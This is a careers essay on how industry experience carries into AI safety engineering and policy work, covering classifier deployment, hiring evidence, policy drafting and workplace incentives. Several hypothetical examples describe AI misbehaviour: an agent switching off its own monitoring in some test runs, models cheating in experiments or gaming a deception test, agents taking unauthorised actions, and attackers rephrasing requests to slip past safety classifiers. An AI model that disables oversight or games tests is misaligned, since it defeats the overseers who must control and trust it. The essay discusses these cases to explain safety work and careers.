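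Implementation calls for senior engineers because much of the difficulty lies in the existing system. A new graduate can write a program that blocks a request, but a senior engineer will also ask what a customer's software does when it gets a refusal, which other teams need a warning, and how to switch the program off at night if it malfunctions. People mostly learn to ask these questions by living through outages, which takes years.

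Labs often fill such posts with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems and standards. As with the heart surgeons, experience gained elsewhere may not fully carry over, because a lab's codebase is probably at least as hard to learn as a hospital's routines. An engineer from Google could be better than the internal candidate but still work more slowly for the first six months.

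Teichman's interviewees said that applicants for technical jobs often can't find their way around a large production codebase, quickly understand infrastructure that someone else built, or coordinate with other teams. To address this, MATS proposes letting research fellows practise on shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they would submit changes as part of a group. Big-tech engineers do this every day, so they already have a skill that MATS would have to create a training environment to teach.

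In 2024, Alex Irpan moved internally to the AI safety team at Google DeepMind after eight years in robotics. He expected some of his experience to carry over because other areas of AI would soon face problems that roboticists already had. He had also followed AI safety for some time, and planned to choose projects that used what he knew while he caught up on the rest. But he wrote this soon after switching, so he was predicting what would transfer. Irpan is also a machine-learning researcher, and his case shows more about moving within a lab than about the value of infrastructure skills.

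Anthropic also advertised several safety engineering jobs to outsiders in 2026, and two of them, on the same new team, closely match Teichman's two tracks. The *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* will choose their own projects, run experiments and decide whether to hand an idea to a production team or drop it. The *Software Engineer, Safeguards Labs* will turn the chosen prototypes into reliable services and keep them running. The team plans to have about three researchers for every software engineer.

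The boundary isn't always this clear. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* has an engineer's title, but the job includes designing experiments and building datasets of real abuse. The team hiring for OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* works with researchers to turn safety ideas into "reliable, scalable systems", while the company's *Software Engineer, API Safety* belongs to the product group that sells access to models. Applicants should read the list of duties before deciding which track a job is on.

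Engineering jobs at AI labs were less specialised five years ago. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021), Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote that the company had no hard distinction between researchers and engineers. One of its purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting how its programs communicate. Jones wanted applicants who could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in it, and who had thought carefully about AI and the future. Anthropic had no public product then. Once a lab has millions of users, maintaining the systems they depend on soon becomes a separate job.

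### Taking a safety classifier into production

A safety classifier is a program that reads what people ask a model, or what the model answers, and flags anything harmful. Suppose a researcher builds one that recognises requests for help with biological weapons, and it works well on a few thousand saved examples. The lab wants to run it on 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

The classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. But with nearly 10 million harmless requests a day, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and catches 95 harmful requests, so less than 1% of its flags are correct.

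The usual solution is to send everything the fast classifier flags to a slower, more careful check. Suppose the slow check keeps 95% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the fast classifier's.

| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right | Daily review at 2 minutes a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast classifier alone | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
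| Fast classifier, then slow check | about 90 | about 100 | 47% | 6 hours |

One person could do the reviewing instead of 42, but about ten harmful requests a day would get past the system instead of five. The result depends heavily on the two checks being independent. If both wrongly flag harmless requests containing the word "virus", the slow check might still flag 20% of the false alarms, leaving 2,000 a day.

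Users notice when a model takes longer to reply. If the fast classifier takes 50 milliseconds and the slow check takes a second, running both on every request would add more than a second to each answer. Running the slow check only on the one request in a thousand that gets flagged cuts the average delay to about 51 milliseconds. Infrastructure engineers routinely deal with problems like this. For its *Staff Software Engineer, Cloud Inference Safeguards* role, Anthropic asks for someone who can find where in another company's cloud system a safety check will least harm speed and stability.

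An experienced engineer would stage the release, first running the classifier on perhaps 1% of requests and watching the results, which engineers call canarying. That sample would contain 100,000 requests a day and produce about 100 false alarms. If a new version flags twice as many harmless requests as the old one, false alarms will rise to about 200 a day, and the engineer will probably notice within hours. But the sample contains only one harmful request a day on average, so if the new version misses half of the harmful requests, the engineer is very unlikely to find out from canarying.

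A classifier can also fail unnoticed after full release. If an update left the fast classifier unable to recognise any harmful request but its false alarms continued as usual, its daily flags would fall from about 10,095 to 10,000. False alarms vary by about 100 a day by chance, so nobody would notice the drop on a graph. Anthropic's listing for a *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards Infrastructure and Evals* says the consequences of a failure like this can be "invisible until someone looks closely".

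When a system that catches harmful requests fails, the failure is much harder to spot than an ordinary outage. Customers complain about an outage, but the people who benefit from this kind of failure have every reason to keep quiet. The engineer therefore has to send known harmful requests through the live system every day and count how many it catches. If it catches 190 out of 200 on Monday and 160 on Tuesday, something has broken.

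Someone must also decide what happens when the classifier doesn't respond in time. If the system lets the request through, an attacker may look for inputs that make the classifier time out, such as very long ones. If it blocks the request, a ten-minute outage will turn away about 69,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless.

**Logging and access control.** To investigate a flag, the lab needs a record of the request and of each check's result and version. These logs contain private conversations and sometimes dangerous information, so only a few people should be able to read them. Even fewer should be able to switch off the classifier. In the cloud job mentioned above, some customers' data has to stay in a particular region, so the engineer has to detect abuse there without copying the evidence elsewhere.

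The lab also needs to know what is running where. Five models on three cloud platforms with four safeguards each make 60 combinations to check. At ten minutes each, that takes one person ten hours for every launch. Anthropic's *Staff+ Site Reliability Engineer, Safeguards ML Infra* asks for someone to automate such checks and build a registry that shows which safeguard is live on which model, and who put it there. (A site reliability engineer keeps production systems running.)

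**On-call duty.** Suppose a new version of a safeguard triples false alarms at three in the morning. In most services, the engineer on call would restore the previous version and investigate later in the morning. But if the lab released the new version to stop a new kind of attack, restoring the old one would let that attack work again. The engineer has to judge which problem is worse, perhaps with nobody senior awake to ask. Some out-of-hours work is tied to launches instead. Anthropic wants one of its safeguards programme managers to be available early in the morning and late in the evening when it releases a model.

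Most of the skills in this example are standard on a good infrastructure team. The main difference is that attackers, unlike disks and networks, adapt after someone fixes a weakness. If a person sends ten differently worded versions of a harmful request, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting past both checks, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. With the fast classifier alone, which misses 5%, it would be about 40%. So the slow check saves hundreds of hours of review but helps a persistent attacker. A good design would also count flags by account and suspend an account after its third or fourth flag.

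The cloud job is for people who can think like a bad actor, ideally with experience in fraud, abuse or trust and safety (the work of keeping harmful users and content off a platform). An engineer from a payment company's fraud team has already dealt with rare events, many false alarms and opponents who adapt. That engineer may suit this job better than someone who spent the same years on storage systems at a more famous company.

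### Where the experience is worth most

The classifier belongs to a production team. Security teams and small research groups use the same engineering skills in different proportions. The ratings are a judgement based on the advertised duties and how each kind of team works.

| Experience from big tech | Production safety team | Security team | Small research group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing changes in stages and undoing them | Direct | Partial | Little |
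| On-call duty and learning from failures | Direct | Direct | Little |
| Working in a codebase of millions of lines | Direct | Partial | Little |
| Controlling who can reach data and machines | Partial | Direct | Partial |
| Writing quick code and throwing it away | Little | Partial | Essential, but often missing |

A senior engineer's experience is most useful on production teams, at labs large enough to have them. Anthropic wants its reliability engineers to set targets for its models' availability and speed, respond to incidents, and help keep the safeguard models running. Someone who has done reliability work for a search engine would find nearly all of this familiar.

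Security is the other strong match, and the job-board figures showed how often labs ask for it. A security team protects a lab's models and research from outside attackers and its own staff. The outside attackers may be patient, skilled groups working for a government, and large technology companies have had to defend themselves against such groups for years.

Jason Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023 to lead its security after more than a decade at Google, most recently running infrastructure security for the Chrome browser, according to his board election biography (OASIS, 2025). Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Vitaly Gudanets later took over as security chief and Clinton became his deputy. Gudanets had spent nearly four years as Netflix's security chief and, before that, more than a decade at Google. Anthropic clearly values this background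 for its top security posts, but two executives' careers don't show how much it helps a typical engineer.

Clinton's earlier account of his team at Google is more useful to someone with no security experience. In *EA Infosec* (2023), an invitation to a book club, he writes that he built the team partly from strong general software engineers interested in security, and retrained them over 18 months. They spent the first five months on a textbook about secure and reliable systems, and new members also shadowed security reviews. Clinton calls the programme successful, but doesn't say how many people started or finished.

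He offered the reading part of the programme to people in effective altruism as eleven one-hour meetings over 22 weeks. He thought someone with about three years' experience on real production systems could keep up, but recent graduates would struggle because the discussion would assume knowledge of how such systems and organisations work. His view is some evidence that ordinary engineering experience helps people learn security, even if it doesn't immediately qualify them for a security job. Anthropic's *Application Security Engineer* role, for example, requires at least five years of hands-on security work.

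In a 2024 MATS study of hiring needs, yams, Jones and colleagues found that technical safety groups with fewer than ten staff wanted machine-learning engineers, but wanted "iterators" even more. Iterators are researchers who can quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Groups of 10 to 30 people most wanted "amplifiers", who manage projects and help researchers get more done. A senior engineer who has led a team might therefore be more useful to a research group of 20 than to one of six.

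Teichman's interviewees also wanted people who can write code for different time horizons. For example, suppose writing proper tests for a program takes 16 hours and saves one hour every time somebody changes it. A production service might change 200 times, so the tests would save 184 hours overall. For an experiment that changes three times before the researchers move on, the tests would take 13 hours more than they save. An engineer who insists on full tests, a design document and two reviewers for that experiment will slow the group down.

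But some checks are worth doing even in code that will be used for only a week. A mistake in the part of a research script that scores the results can produce a false finding, which is more serious than the nuisance of a crash. A good engineer in a small group might leave most of the script untidy and spend an hour testing the scoring by hand.

Nova DasSarma, an infrastructure engineer at Anthropic, learned this kind of judgement outside big tech. The Org's *Nova DasSarma* lists university web development, a Linux administration job and several small companies before Anthropic in 2021. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, DasSarma described building Fletcher, a program that monitors conversations on chat servers and alerts a human moderator when one is about to get out of hand. Parts of it deliberately used slow methods because they were quicker to write and there was too little data for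 speed to matter.

DasSarma got the job after a friend heard that Anthropic needed infrastructure help. One recommendation in the interview is to build a service and release it to the public, because real users do things nobody planned for. Fletcher was a much smaller version of the classifier problem, and DasSarma thought this deployment experience was useful at Anthropic. So big-tech experience wasn't necessary in 2021. This route may be harder now that many advertised jobs ask for five to eight years in industry.

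### What engineers have to learn

How much machine learning an engineer needs to know depends on the job. The table compares an Anthropic opening for an ML infrastructure engineer with the four Anthropic jobs already described that state a machine learning requirement. Anthropic mentions fraud detection and content moderation as ideal backgrounds for the infrastructure job.

| Anthropic job | Experience | Machine-learning knowledge |
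| --- | --- | --- |
| Site reliability engineer, Safeguards ML Infra | 8+ years preferred | Research knowledge not required |
| Staff software engineer, Cloud Inference Safeguards | 7+ years | Experience of running models in production preferred |
| ML infrastructure engineer, Safeguards | 5+ years, in production ML infrastructure | Experience with a framework such as PyTorch |
| Software engineer, Safeguards Labs | 5+ years preferred | Working familiarity with language models |
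| Research engineer, Safeguards Labs | A record of leading research projects | Working familiarity with language models; training experience preferred |

The reliability job, advertised in August 2026, is the clearest opening for an infrastructure engineer. Anthropic says the new hire will learn the machine learning on the job, and that it cares most about a record of changing critical systems safely. This job and the cloud job both pay $405,000 to $485,000, so a senior engineer from Google may not face the pay cut that moving to a nonprofit would require.

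Experiment design is harder to learn while doing other work. Big-tech engineers may have run tests on millions of users, where even a tiny difference is unlikely to be luck. A safety researcher may have 100 runs of a model with a warning in its instructions and 100 without. If the model cheats in 12 runs with the warning and 20 without, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs of each and the same rates, it would be almost five. But more runs wouldn't show whether the change came from what the warning said or from the extra length it added to the instructions. The engineer would have to think of that possibility and test a neutral sentence of the same length.

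Some of what senior engineers know is also specific to their employer. Google has its own systems for building, releasing and monitoring software, and an engineer may have used little else after eight years there. In their job advertisements, the labs ask for hands-on experience with commercial cloud services such as Amazon's, and in some cases with Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines. The engineer will still understand why a release should happen in stages, but may need weeks to learn how to carry it out with unfamiliar tools.

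At a small organisation, the missing colleagues may matter more than the missing tools. A Google engineer whose storage system fails can call the team that built it. In a group of ten, that engineer may be the storage team, and also the person who fixes the office wifi. Someone who has already set up a whole service alone, perhaps as a side project, will find this less of a shock. (Habits that promotion rewards at a large company can cause separate problems.)

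### Do AI coding tools make seniority more or less valuable?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Its share at frontier organisations was approaching 80–90% by late 2025, according to the abstract of a cybersecurity talk published by IT Revolution. So an engineer whose main strength is writing correct code quickly has less to offer than a few years ago.

Teichman's interviewees still thought experience had become more valuable. Some lab teams said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build whole features without help. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools. They noticed when an agent's code was poorly designed and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted the code and ended up with a tangled codebase that somebody had to rewrite.

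Suppose an agent produces ten changes a day and one of them has a serious design flaw. A senior engineer who catches 80% of these flaws lets about one through in a five-day week. A junior who catches 30% lets through three or four. If the agent becomes twice as fast and its error rate stays the same, those numbers double to about two and seven. The gap would shrink if newer agents made fewer design mistakes or got better at finding their own.

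The finding warrants some caution. Most interviewees were team leads, founders or hiring managers, so senior people were judging the value of seniority. MATS didn't measure anybody's output, and the tools have changed a lot in the year since. Interviewees also expected demand to fall for junior technical work within two to five years, and to rise for people with research taste, good judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. A reader who asked how well the 2024 study's predictions had held up was told that MATS hadn't formally checked.

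Job advertisements from 2026 fit the interviews so far. For the reliability job, Anthropic tells applicants to expect to use Claude "aggressively" to automate their own work, and it still prefers at least eight years of experience. For the cloud job, it treats skill with AI coding agents as a bonus but asks for seven years in software. These advertisements show what a lab wants, which isn't proof that the more experienced applicants do better once hired. (Whether juniors will still get the practice that made today's senior engineers good is a separate problem.)

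AI tools could also help outsiders compete with a lab's own staff. An agent can search millions of lines of code and explain in minutes what a program does and which other programs depend on it. That should help a newcomer from Google or Amazon become useful sooner, and weaken one of the labs' reasons for filling these posts internally. The agent will help less with things nobody wrote down, such as why the team abandoned an earlier classifier.

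## How far do these backgrounds help in AI policy work?

Consultants, bank staff and engineers can do a good deal of AI policy work, but they rarely know how to get a political decision made. They are more useful for preparing such decisions and putting the resulting rules into practice inside companies.

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, putting ideas into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with good ones. Suppose a think tank wants AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. Someone has to find out who could require this, perhaps a minister, a regulator or a legislative committee. They then have to draft a few options, write a memo short enough for a busy person to finish, and find allies who will support one of the options. If it becomes law, an agency has to turn the rule into a procedure, with a form, a deadline and someone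 to read the reports.

The ratings below are judgements based on what each job involves. Trading and deal-making have much less in common with policy work than compliance does, so the finance ratings are for a bank compliance officer, who makes sure the bank obeys its regulators.

| Part of policy work | Strategy consultant | Bank compliance officer | Infrastructure engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
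| Find who can decide | Partial | Partial | Little |
| Draft options | Direct | Partial | Partial |
| Write a short memo for a busy reader | Direct | Partial | Partial |
| Build support among people who disagree | Partial | Little | Partial |
| Turn a rule into a procedure | Partial | Direct | Direct, if the rule is technical |

Consultants are used to working out who can approve a plan at a client company, where the chief executive can usually settle the matter, but hardly anyone in a legislature can order others to agree.

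Engineers may have more practice at the last task than they realise. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and its *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* describes Lauren Luo, a software engineer who built privacy systems at Instagram for responding to consent orders, which are binding settlements with a regulator. Luo then joined Senator Amy Klobuchar's office.

### The gap that hiring managers report

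Interviewees told MATS Research that the main thing applicants for governance jobs lacked was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong applicants didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what powers regulators have. Employers also wanted people who could build relationships with opponents, accept partial wins and put up with frustrating processes. They thought these social skills separated successful candidates from strong analysts who struggled.

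A hypothetical incident-reporting bill would bring 100 incidents a year to the government's attention but has a 10% chance of passing. A compromise covering only the largest companies would catch 60 a year and has a 50% chance. On average, the full bill yields 10 reported incidents a year (0.1 × 100) and the compromise yields 30 (0.5 × 60), so the compromise looks better.

Any consultant can do that multiplication, but the 10% and the 50% are hard to estimate because they depend on things like whether the committee's chair has promised the companies to block the full bill. If the full bill's real chance of passing were 40%, the compromise would be a mistake. A weak law can also do harm by making people think the government has the problem under control, a risk 80,000 Hours warns about.

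People learn most of this by working in or near government. MATS therefore suggests placing trainees with congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which it considers far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty. Consultants whose clients were government departments will have a head start, as will compliance officers who have dealt with regulators for years. For graduates considering a consulting offer, 80,000 Hours' *Alternatives to consulting* suggests think-tank jobs and certain congressional staff posts instead.

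Some obstacles are unrelated to skill. Most US federal posts require citizenship, and many government policy jobs are partisan. 80,000 Hours warns that past ties to one party, including donations, can effectively rule someone out of many jobs with the other.

Research jobs at think tanks require less political skill, because the people there deal mainly with other researchers. But 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* calls research experience the most important qualification for these jobs. Consultants may have done plenty of research, but they often can't show it because it belongs to the client.

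### A two-page brief on incident reporting

Suppose a member of the US House of Representatives wants two pages on whether AI companies should have to report serious incidents. A consultant, a bank compliance officer and a reliability engineer each write a draft.

**The consultant** splits the question into what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how fast. The two-page draft compares three options on the first page and recommends one on the second. It is the most readable of the three drafts.

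The choice of which agency a bill puts in charge affects which congressional committees get a say, and a consultant may miss this by treating the choice as a question of who has the right staff. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while the Committee on Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection. A member who sits on one committee may not want a bill that falls under the other's jurisdiction.

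The consultant might also recommend sending reports to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, because it has technical experts. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Some legislators might then refuse to send it confidential reports.

**The compliance officer** knows that the definition of a reportable incident will decide whether the law works. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day and take an unauthorised action in one of every 10,000. If the law covers every unauthorised action, the company must file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. Reading them at ten minutes each would take more than three full-time officials. If the law covers only unauthorised actions that cause damage outside the company or get past a security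 control, perhaps one in a thousand, the company will file about 37 reports a year.

The officer would also ask when the deadline starts, because "within 72 hours" could mean 72 hours after the incident or 72 hours after the company decides it was serious. If the law punishes missed reports but not needless ones, companies will report any incident they are unsure about.

A bank compliance officer who moves into AI policy may assume that the regulator already has inspectors, long experience and the power to demand documents, as bank regulators do, although a new AI office might have six staff. The officer could also write rules that a bank's compliance department would find easy to follow but a 15-person start-up couldn't.

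**The reliability engineer** knows from investigating outages that three days later a team often still can't explain what happened, so the engineer proposes a short notice within 72 hours and a full account after 30 days. The draft also requires companies to preserve their logs, since a company that deletes them after two weeks may have nothing left to investigate. The engineer also asks for reports of near misses, because engineers often learn as much from them as from accidents.

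The engineer's old team wrote honest accounts of failures partly because nobody got punished for them. A report sent to the government may end up in court or in a newspaper, so the company's lawyers will remove anything embarrassing. The legislator therefore has to choose between confidential reports, which may be franker, and public ones, which let outsiders check on the companies and the government. The engineer may write the draft without noticing that this is a political choice.

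Together the three could write a good brief. An experienced congressional aide would still have to add which member of the other party might support the bill, what that member would want in return, and whether the bill could pass as part of the annual defence bill if it would fail on its own. The aide might also cut the near misses to win over an opponent, and the engineer would have to accept that.

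### Jobs where knowing companies is the expertise

Some policy jobs depend less on politics than on knowing how companies work. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* says that governments often rely on private auditors to check whether companies follow regulations, because this is the best way to find people with the right expertise. 80,000 Hours expects this work to grow as more AI rules take effect. Some auditors test models for dangerous abilities, while others could check a company's security or its use of computing power.

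Suppose a lab says that only 30 people can copy its most advanced model. An auditor from an accounting firm would ask for the access records, pick some names at random and look for the approval behind each one. They'd also check whether people who left last year still have access. An infrastructure engineer would point out that programs have accounts too, and that one of these might be able to copy the model with nobody watching.

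**Risk management** involves working out what could go wrong, how bad it would be and who must act. A bank's risk officer would want to know who at an AI lab can stop the release of a model, and whether that person's bonus depends on the release. Estimating the risk is harder, because there are no records of AI catastrophes to study as a bank studies its thousands of unpaid loans.

Work on **technical standards** needs people who can get rival companies to agree on exact definitions. Rae Moar, listed in TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, built testing infrastructure at Google and led the effort to agree on open-source testing standards. That experience is unusually direct preparation, and it also takes some of the patience with disagreement that employers find scarce.

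**Incident response** suits engineers and security staff who have had to decide what to shut down before they knew the cause. At a government institute, they could help officials judge which reports are urgent, though they would need to get used to asking companies for information they could once look up themselves.

**Compliance inside a lab** means turning a law or a company promise into tasks for particular teams. Someone has to decide which test satisfies a requirement, who signs off on the result and what happens if the team misses the deadline. Former bank compliance staff know this work well, but they need engineers to tell them whether the test measures anything useful.

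The technical bar for many of these jobs is lower than people assume. 80,000 Hours says that people in Washington often highly value the knowledge of someone with only a bachelor's degree in computer science. Except at the AI labs, these jobs pay much less than the same person could earn in industry.

Some government work also closely resembles consulting. Jobsgopublic's *Strategy associate*, a British job advertisement, is for someone who can present strategic recommendations to senior leaders, work independently and catch errors early. Knowledge of frontier AI is desirable but not required, and applicants can instead show that they learn technical subjects quickly.

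### People who made the move

Ben Carroll worked in management consulting and political due diligence before joining the British government, according to *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a page from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Carroll held posts at the Ministry of Defence, led work on AI regulation at the technology department, and now works on national security policy at the UK AI Security Institute. Carroll has so much government experience that the consulting work probably did little to help in getting the current job.

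Markus Anderljung was a senior consultant at EY Sweden and is now head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford. He was also seconded to the UK Cabinet Office, according to Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung*. Jakob Mökander has worked in McKinsey's risk practice, completed a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute and published widely on AI auditing. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jakob Mökander*, he was a research fellow at GovAI before becoming director of science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, which works on many subjects besides AI.

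The best-known example from finance is Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US AI Safety Institute, the government's first AI testing body. She had been a senior vice president at Capital One's investing business, but according to NIST she had also worked in the Obama and Biden White Houses, so someone who has only worked at a bank is unlikely to follow the same path.

Nine of the ten senior fellows in the 2026 IAPS fellowship had worked in government or diplomacy, served in the armed forces or held elected office. Carroll is the only one of all 28 fellows whose biography mentions management consulting. Technology companies are better represented at TechCongress, where four of the 16 fellows who started in January 2026 came from Google, Meta, LinkedIn or GitHub. Two others had worked at EY and Booz Allen Hamilton, and none listed McKinsey, Bain or BCG. However, many of these fellows work on privacy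 or child safety as well as AI, and winning a fellowship doesn't prove that someone does the job well.

First-person accounts suggest that contacts matter too. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations* mostly credits a referral earned by volunteering at a French AI safety organisation. The employer also needed to quickly find a French speaker who knew about AI safety. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a Canadian who gave up the job search describes an application question about the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on. They had no good answer because they had never worked in the field.

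There is less public evidence on hiring for policy jobs than for any other kind of job covered so far. MATS did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws its list of policy skills from five posts, and the fullest public account of policy hiring that it found dates from 2023. *Aptitudes for AI governance work* also describes the skills these jobs need, but it draws on only about five hours of conversations with people who were hiring. The ratings and the three drafts above are so far reasonable guesses, and one good survey of policy employers could change them.

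### Do former industry staff favour industry?

People who come from the companies they are meant to regulate may go easy on them because they own shares, have friends there or hope to go back. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argues that AI companies also hire former officials to get lax rules and lucrative contracts. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the companies while still in government.

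Both parties in Washington have made or faced this kind of accusation. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, claimed that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration's policy "from the inside". The *Washington Examiner*'s *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* points out that two officials' ties to CSET don't prove that the think tank or its donors dictated the officials' views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

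The usual reply is that rules fail when nobody involved knows how companies will respond. In October 2022, the US restricted exports of AI chips above a performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' review of technical governance. A former chip engineer might have asked which specifications Nvidia could change cheaply. Officials could have asked Nvidia itself, but its staff had good reason not to point out the loophole.

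This is a good argument for having industry experts help write rules, but a weaker one for letting them decide how strict the rules should be, since that depends on how much risk the public should bear.

Governments can deal with some conflicts of interest directly. Suppose a former Google engineer helps write rules for Google's models while owning $1 million of its shares. If a decision moved the share price by 2%, the engineer would gain or lose $20,000. Selling the shares would remove this conflict. When the investor Ian Hogarth became chair of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, an agreement limited the related investments he could hold, according to the UK government. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024), from Britain's technology department, DSIT, records that Clifford, a government AI adviser, sold a stake in the company Faculty Science.

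Clifford's case later showed the limits of such declarations. While chairing ARIA, a public research funder, he took a full-time job at Anthropic. He resigned as chair in September 2026 after an MP objected (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The MP, Chi Onwurah, still wanted to see what conflict-of-interest checks the government had carried out (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*).

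Industry ties can also lose someone a job. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was about to lead the US centre now called CAISSI. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Trump administration pushed Burns out after four days because of ties to Anthropic. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

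There is little evidence on how often industry experience changes what officials do. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers of US agencies and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers. That is mild evidence that government AI jobs don't regularly lead civil servants to jobs at companies. But someone who came from a technology company and went back to one would also be continuing an existing career.

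Selling shares in a former employer doesn't change how a person thinks. An engineer who spent ten years at Google may sincerely believe that 30 days is a reasonable time to explain an accident, because that is how long it always took there. Someone who has never worked at a technology company is more likely to ask why it can't be done in ten days.

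## Which habits and incentives fail to carry over?

Ten years at one employer shape how people work and what they consider reasonable. The habits most likely to cause trouble in AI safety are those that earned bonuses and promotions elsewhere, such as keeping a client happy, guarding a profitable idea or moving on as soon as a product launches.

### Why people neglect what nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill students for the test and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

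Suppose a safety researcher divides the week between writing reports, which a manager can count, and checking results, which nobody sees. If *r* is the hours spent on reports, the researcher earns

pay = salary + *b* × *r*

where *b* is a bonus. How tired the researcher gets depends only on the total hours worked. Moving an hour from checking to writing therefore adds *b* to their pay and costs them nothing, so they have a reason to keep doing it until no checking is left. This is true however small the bonus is.

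To illustrate the damage the bonus does, suppose the value of the work is the hours spent writing reports multiplied by the hours spent checking them, so unchecked reports are worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it between tasks as the employer asks. In this example, people work 40 hours without the bonus and 50 with it.

| | Hours writing | Hours checking | Value |
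| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary only | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Bonus, researcher follows the money | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus, researcher still checks a little | 45 | 5 | 225 |
| Bonus, researcher checks more | 40 | 10 | 400 |

With the bonus, the researcher works longer but may produce nothing useful. Even a conscientious researcher has to reserve more than ten hours for checking before the employer benefits from the extra work. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that if a job is worthless without some task that nobody can measure, a fixed wage is better than a bonus tied to the measured task.

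They thought this could explain why people who ran franchised fast-food restaurants kept at least 90% of sales, before their costs, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually got no bonus. A manager with a large sales bonus and no stake in the restaurant's future might let it run down.

A bonus does less harm when the tasks support each other, for example when careful checking makes the next report quicker to write. An employer can also split the tasks between teams. A lab could pay one team for shipping a model on time and have another team, whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, check whether the model is safe.

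Someone who has worked under one set of rewards for years may no longer notice what those rewards leave out. A consultant who joins a nonprofit on a flat salary may therefore keep old habits, although in a model where people respond to the rewards they face now, the consultant would change immediately.

### Consultants and unwelcome findings

A consulting firm soon knows whether a client is satisfied and wants another project, but it may never learn whether the advice was right.

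Keith Yost, who joined BCG's Dubai office after studying at MIT, described a bad case of deference to clients in The Tech's *The story BCG offered me $16,000 not to tell* (2010). He estimated that one client's plan would lose a billion dollars. His manager told him it wasn't their place to question what the client wanted. At another point the manager said, "Change the numbers, but don't change the conclusion." Yost objected once, then kept quiet because he thought pressing the point would end his career at the firm.

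Yost also found dishonest analysis harder to produce than honest analysis. An honest analyst can explain why an estimate is rough, but Yost had no such explanation to give if someone questioned a figure, so every number on his slides had to look consistent with the others.

This is one man's account of one office, written after he lost his job and refused a payment that came with a non-disclosure agreement. Other consultants have surely had managers who supported them when they brought bad news. But any firm that depends on repeat business has some reason to avoid upsetting a client.

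Some AI safety organisations are in a similar position because they test models that a lab has agreed to share. Suppose a tester finds that an AI agent switched off its own monitoring in six of 200 runs. A frank tester would report a rate of about 3%, with a plausible range of 1% to 6%, and add that 3% of 100,000 tasks a day is 3,000. A former consultant who wants access to the next model might instead write that monitoring was "robust overall, with opportunities to strengthen it". An executive who read only that sentence would see no reason to delay the release.

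Polished documents can cause a milder version of the same problem. Six cases look more conclusive in a well-designed chart than in a rough note labelled "only six cases, please check these".

### Traders, profit and secrecy

Profit is a fairly good measure of a trader's work because it covers most of what the firm wants, but it leaves out losses that haven't happened yet. A strategy might make $1 million in 99 months out of 100 and lose $200 million in the other one. On average it would lose about $1 million a month, but a trader who ran it for two years would have a 79% chance of never seeing the big loss and might collect two good bonuses.

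Well-run trading firms teach people to refuse any trade that could bankrupt the firm, however profitable it looks. That habit would be very useful in AI safety, but a trader from a less careful firm might treat two years without an accident as proof that a system is safe.

Secrecy is a more common problem, since a profitable idea is worth less once competitors know it. Traders learn to share ideas only with close colleagues. On Jane Street's recruiting page, *Get to Know Us*, a trader describes sitting with researchers and developers from different groups and says many other finance companies are more siloed, so even sharing within a firm may be unusual. Detailed first-hand accounts of secrecy are hard to find, perhaps because the people who could write them have signed confidentiality agreements.

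Suppose a former trader discovers that models can pass a popular deception test just by giving short answers. At a trading firm, they'd keep quiet until they had made full use of it. If they do the same in AI safety and four other groups each waste two months on the test, the field loses eight months of work. A rough note to those groups in the first week would have prevented most of that loss.

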